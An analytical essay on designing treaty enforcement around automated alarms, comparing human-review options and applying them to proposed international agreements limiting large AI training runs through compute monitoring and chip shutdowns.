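Few people disputed in 2016 that Spain and Portugal had missed their targets, and no single government could have vetoed a fine, but the Commission did not want to propose one. With Iran, three governments were willing to start the penalty, but Russia and China disputed its legality and refused to help enforce it. A treaty designer can remove a hostile government's veto by reversing the default, and can prevent other kinds of stalling by applying the same default to appointments and renewals. But a penalty that depends on many governments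 will still be weak if important ones reject the finding behind it or consider it too burdensome to carry out.

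## Deciding where people should stand between an automated alarm and enforcement

The Iran deal and the EU's budget rules made some penalties hard to stop, but people still had to start them. Software could do that instead. It already produces the first lists of events for monitoring the nuclear test ban, and a treaty could let it order an inspection or cut off a state's trade as soon as a reading passes a set limit. The treaty's designer would have to decide which steps after an alarm need a human decision.

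Where people need to review alarms depends largely on how often the software is wrong. In the earlier worked example, an inspection made sense if an accusation had at least about a 5% chance of being true, and a sanction if it had at least a 60% chance. The network in that example raised 0.09 true alarms a year, so it could raise up to 1.8 false alarms a year and still justify an inspection after every alarm. To justify a sanction after every alarm, it could raise only 0.06 false alarms a year, or one every 17 years. Software that makes one or two mistakes a year might therefore be accurate enough to send inspectors without human review, but not nearly accurate enough to impose sanctions.

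Four designs cover most of the choices:

| Design | Main gain | Main danger | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human step | Nobody can delay or block the response | A faulty or faked signal punishes an innocent state | Snapback, though a government had to start it |
| Automatic inspection, vote before any penalty | Inspectors arrive while the evidence is fresh | Frequent pointless inspections, which also expose secrets | The CWC's challenge inspection, though a member has to request it |
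| Expert review before both | Specialists can catch technical mistakes and explain their reasons | A few people, open to pressure, make a partly political choice | Kyoto's enforcement branch |
| Political vote before both | Governments share responsibility for what follows | Allies protect a violator | The CTBT |

No arms control treaty has adopted the first design. Britain's early proposal for the test ban would have let the organisation's staff trigger an inspection, which places it between the second and third designs.

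### What proposed AI agreements would do with an alarm

This choice arises in proposals to limit advanced AI. Developers train the largest AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and often run for weeks. Sensors could monitor those chips around the clock, so machines would raise many of the alarms.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the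 10²⁴ limit. Owners would also have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Two other texts focus on checking compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines how states could check rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible, more modest agreement in which the United States and China warn each other about large training runs.

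| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Daley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises an alarm | Chip registers, cameras, power and network sensors, satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Security features in chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, intelligence | Tamper-evident records of chip use, compared with chip inventories and other monitoring |
| Who judges it | The United States and China, by consensus | The verifying side, perhaps with several parties approving any enforcement | A jointly governed secretariat, under rules agreed in advance |
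| How fast | 36 hours to acknowledge a concern, five days to explain, 24 hours to admit inspectors | No deadlines in the steps for ambiguous findings | A "rapid challenge process" with no deadlines |
| False alarms | No procedure | A series of steps, from questions to a temporary shutdown | Joint testing beforehand, but no procedure for a particular false alarm |
| Abusive challenges | No penalty, but at most 20 inspections a year in any one country | No penalty in those steps | No penalty |

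Inspectors would use sensors less than the table might suggest. According to Scher and colleagues, satellites and power monitoring are very useful for finding sites with 10,000 chips or more. To find a hidden group of 100 chips, inspectors would rely more on sales records, informants in the black market and whistleblowers. People would therefore raise many of the alarms about small sites, and someone would have to judge whether each report was honest and accurate.

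MIRI's draft screens inspection requests more strictly than the CTBT does. Any member could ask for an inspection, but the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this rule. Nothing in the draft stops a council member from vetoing an inspection of its own territory, so either country could block one alone. Under the CTBT, an accused state with a council seat would escape inspection only if at least 21 other members did not vote for the inspection.

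The draft is far more permissive about force. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The action has to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The council reviews it afterwards, but the attacker could presumably veto a finding against itself if it had a seat. The United States could therefore bomb a Chinese data centre without anyone's consent, even though it would need China's consent to inspect it. The stricter rule should apply to force, because a false alarm does much more harm if it leads to an air strike than if it leads to an inspection. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but a government that expects a veto has little reason to wait.

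An honest mistake could also look very serious under this text, which treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The rule would cover an engineer who underestimated the size of a training run as well as a government running a secret project.

Some of the draft's milder measures need no prior vote. Its technical staff could pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also require a site to switch off its chips if monitoring gave too little assurance about how they were being used. These orders would stand unless either council member vetoed them. This is a sensible default for temporary measures, although the veto again lets each of the two powers protect its own companies.

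Baker and colleagues handle doubtful evidence more carefully. One of their checks repeats some of a data centre's declared calculations and compares the results. An honest operator could fail this check, because AI programs often use random numbers, and computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the total. They suggest recording the random numbers and using whole-number arithmetic, so that repeating an honestly declared calculation gives the same result. This would prevent many false alarms that people would otherwise have to review.

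Faulty hardware could still cause a mismatch, but rarely. The paper cites studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of operation. A site with 100,000 chips would run for 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it would average at most about two such errors. Running the calculation again would usually show that the mismatch was a fluke.

If the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifying side first ask questions, then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, and then use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, it could demand that the site switch off its chips while the investigation continues. They also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from splitting one large violation into several ambiguous ones. This is risky because an innocent state could build up penalties from a series of false alarms.

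*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deliberately excludes enforcement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) deals with only one part of the problem. It recommends inspecting only the largest groups of chips, perhaps by checking a few at random for tampering with the remote monitoring. A random check does not require an accusation, so nobody has to judge whether a government had a good reason to ask for it.

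### How much governments should decide

The best argument for a political vote is that someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and software cannot. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. A state is also more likely to accept a penalty if other governments took responsibility for the decision.

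Governments could settle much of this in advance by agreeing on a limit, but a limit can go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a system as capable as one that had needed nine times as many. Their draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but people would still have to revise the limits, which they can do without voting on every alarm.

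Governments may also know things that the sensors do not record. This can help, for example when they know that a site has just started a harmless new project. But it can also mislead them, as it did American officials in the Kara Sea affair.

Software errors can be hard to recognise because they often occur together. Suppose three sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 100. All three will go off together on only one day in a million if their errors are independent, but this could happen on one day in 100 if the errors all come from the same faulty program. A treaty that automatically punished a state after three alarms would offer far less protection against mistaken punishment than its drafters expected. A reviewer could ask whether the alarms had a common cause. The drafters could also reduce the problem by requiring different kinds of evidence, such as a power reading and a whistleblower's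 account.

States could also tamper with sensors. A rival could fake a reading to trigger a penalty without persuading any government, and a host could alter a sensor to hide a violation. But a diplomat from a small foreign ministry is unlikely to spot a hacked sensor, so the risks of tampering and shared errors are good reasons to have engineers examine an alarm but much weaker reasons to have governments vote on it.

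The main objection to any human step is that it would take too long. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in under three hours. No council could meet and vote in that time. Daley warns that an alarm that comes after a developer has trained and copied a model provides "information, not a warning". The council could still vote on a penalty afterwards, but only an automatic response could stop the run.

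Votes also let a state with enough allies predict that it will escape. The OPCW's record shows how reliably some governments support their allies, and under MIRI's draft two states would not need any. An automatic inspection threatens every violator equally, but it can also be predictable, because a violator who knows the exact limit can stay just below it. Under MIRI's draft, a developer might try to split a project among many groups of 15 chips. The draft prohibits this, but software that checked only the number of chips at one site would count each group as legal.

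These arguments favour letting experts or an automatic rule start an inspection, because delay and protection by allies do the most damage before anyone has looked at the site. They also favour reserving a vote of governments for serious penalties, where legitimacy matters most.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Human review is useful only if the reviewers sometimes disagree with the software for good reasons. In the most famous example, Soviet early-warning satellites reported on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm.

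Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches. All five warnings came from this same error, so they did not corroborate one another.

The incident shows that a person can catch such a mistake, but not that people usually do. Petrov later admitted that he had never been certain, and he thought that some of his colleagues would have reported an attack. He could also compare the alarm with radar, a separate source of evidence. A reviewer of AI monitoring might have no second source. Baker and colleagues would ideally have compliance tests report only whether a site passed or failed, to protect commercial and military secrets, but a reviewer who sees only "fail" cannot tell a violation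 from a broken sensor.

In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that human failures also played a part, and that operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings. The organisation had taught operators to rely on the automation, and they did not correct its errors.

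Horowitz and Kahn studied this tendency in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they made the adviser sound and examined when people changed their answers to follow the advice.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference. This pattern is worrying for a council of diplomats, because many of them will have used AI without studying how it fails.

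The comparison has limits. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public partly because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they see no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from the public. Ambassadors have advisers, several days and instructions from home, so they may be less likely to accept a machine's answer without thinking. They also have political reasons to accept or reject it, which the participants in the experiment did not have.

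Training seems to help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy had more realistic views of AI than the general public and were less likely to rely on it too much. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on the problem from a military population. It also warns that leaders higher up can cause errors through the way they organise the work, which seems to have happened with the Patriot. The seismic analysts in Vienna are another encouraging example. They get constant practice at overruling software because they delete large numbers of automatic events in their daily work, while a council that sees one serious alarm in ten years would get almost no such practice.

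Even a little excessive trust can make a review much less useful. The panel of seismologists in the earlier example passed only 5% of false alarms, and 11% of the accusations that survived were genuine. Suppose the panel accepts the software's answer without question in one case out of ten and judges the rest as well as before. The share of false alarms that it passes is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%

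It also passes 73% of true alarms, but only about 4% of the accusations it passes are now genuine, which is below the 5% that would justify an inspection. If the panel accepts the software's answer six times out of ten, the figure falls to 1.3%, hardly better than the 0.9% with no review.

A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring reviewers to study the raw data and record their own opinion before they see the software's result. It could also occasionally mix old false alarms into their cases to check that reviewers still catch the errors. Both measures would be much easier to apply to a standing panel of experts than to a council of ambassadors.

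### One data centre under the four designs

Suppose that sensors at a declared data centre with 1,000 H100 chips detect what looks like a secret training run. The site has permission only to run existing AI models. By Scher and colleagues' figures, such a run would pass the 10²² limit in less than three hours and the banned size of 10²⁴ after 11.7 days. Assume that the alarm sounds as soon as the run starts, and that:

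- inspectors arrive one day after someone orders an inspection, and report four days later;
- experts need two days for each decision, and governments need five;
- any penalty includes an order to switch off the chips, which the site obeys.

MIRI's draft sets the one-day limit for access and gives an accused state five days to explain itself. The other figures are invented.

| Design | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 30, if the alarm was true | Day 30, if the alarm was false |
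|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human step | The chips are off and the penalty applies | No change | The run ended almost as soon as it began | The innocent site is still off, unless the treaty allows an appeal |
| Automatic inspection, vote before any penalty | Inspectors arrive | Inspectors report | The run ended on day 10, 85% complete | Inspectors found nothing and left on day 5 |
| Expert review before both | Experts study the data | Inspectors have been on site for two days | The run ended on day 9, 77% complete | Experts probably dismissed the alarm on day 2 |
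| Political vote before both | Governments wait for an explanation | Governments vote on an inspection | The run finished on day 12, and a penalty followed on day 15 at the earliest | Governments refused an inspection, or inspectors found nothing by day 10 |

The second and third designs only just stop the run before it reaches the banned size. Both would have been too late if the sensors had taken three days to notice it. A developer would also keep most of the benefit of a run that was 85% complete. With the automatic inspection, a guilty operator might stop as soon as inspectors arrived on day 1, an advantage the table leaves out. Under the political vote, the accused state could escape altogether if it or an ally had a veto.

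The design with no human step does best against a real violation and worst against a false alarm. A temporary automatic shutdown would keep most of its advantage against real violations. The chips would shut down at once and stay off for the two days the experts need to review the alarm. If the experts dismissed it, the site could start up again. If they took it seriously, the chips would stay off until the inspectors reported on day 7, and governments would vote only on further penalties.

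A mistaken two-day shutdown would cost fairly little. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of two dollars an hour for an H100. At that price, a site with 1,000 chips would lose about $96,000 in two days and about $1.4 million in thirty. These figures exclude harm to customers who depend on the site, so a hospital's AI service, for instance, might need an exemption or a backup. A shutdown also requires chips that monitors can switch off or an operator that obeys. A hidden data centre would probably have neither, and someone would first have to find it and get inside.

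People have less time to decide when the site is larger. A site with 10,000 chips would finish the banned run in 1.2 days, so even the experts would decide too late unless the chips were already off. At a site with 100 chips, the run would take 117 days, and governments could vote on both the inspection and the penalty with more than three months to spare. A treaty could therefore require automatic temporary shutdowns only at the largest sites and give people more time to decide about small ones.
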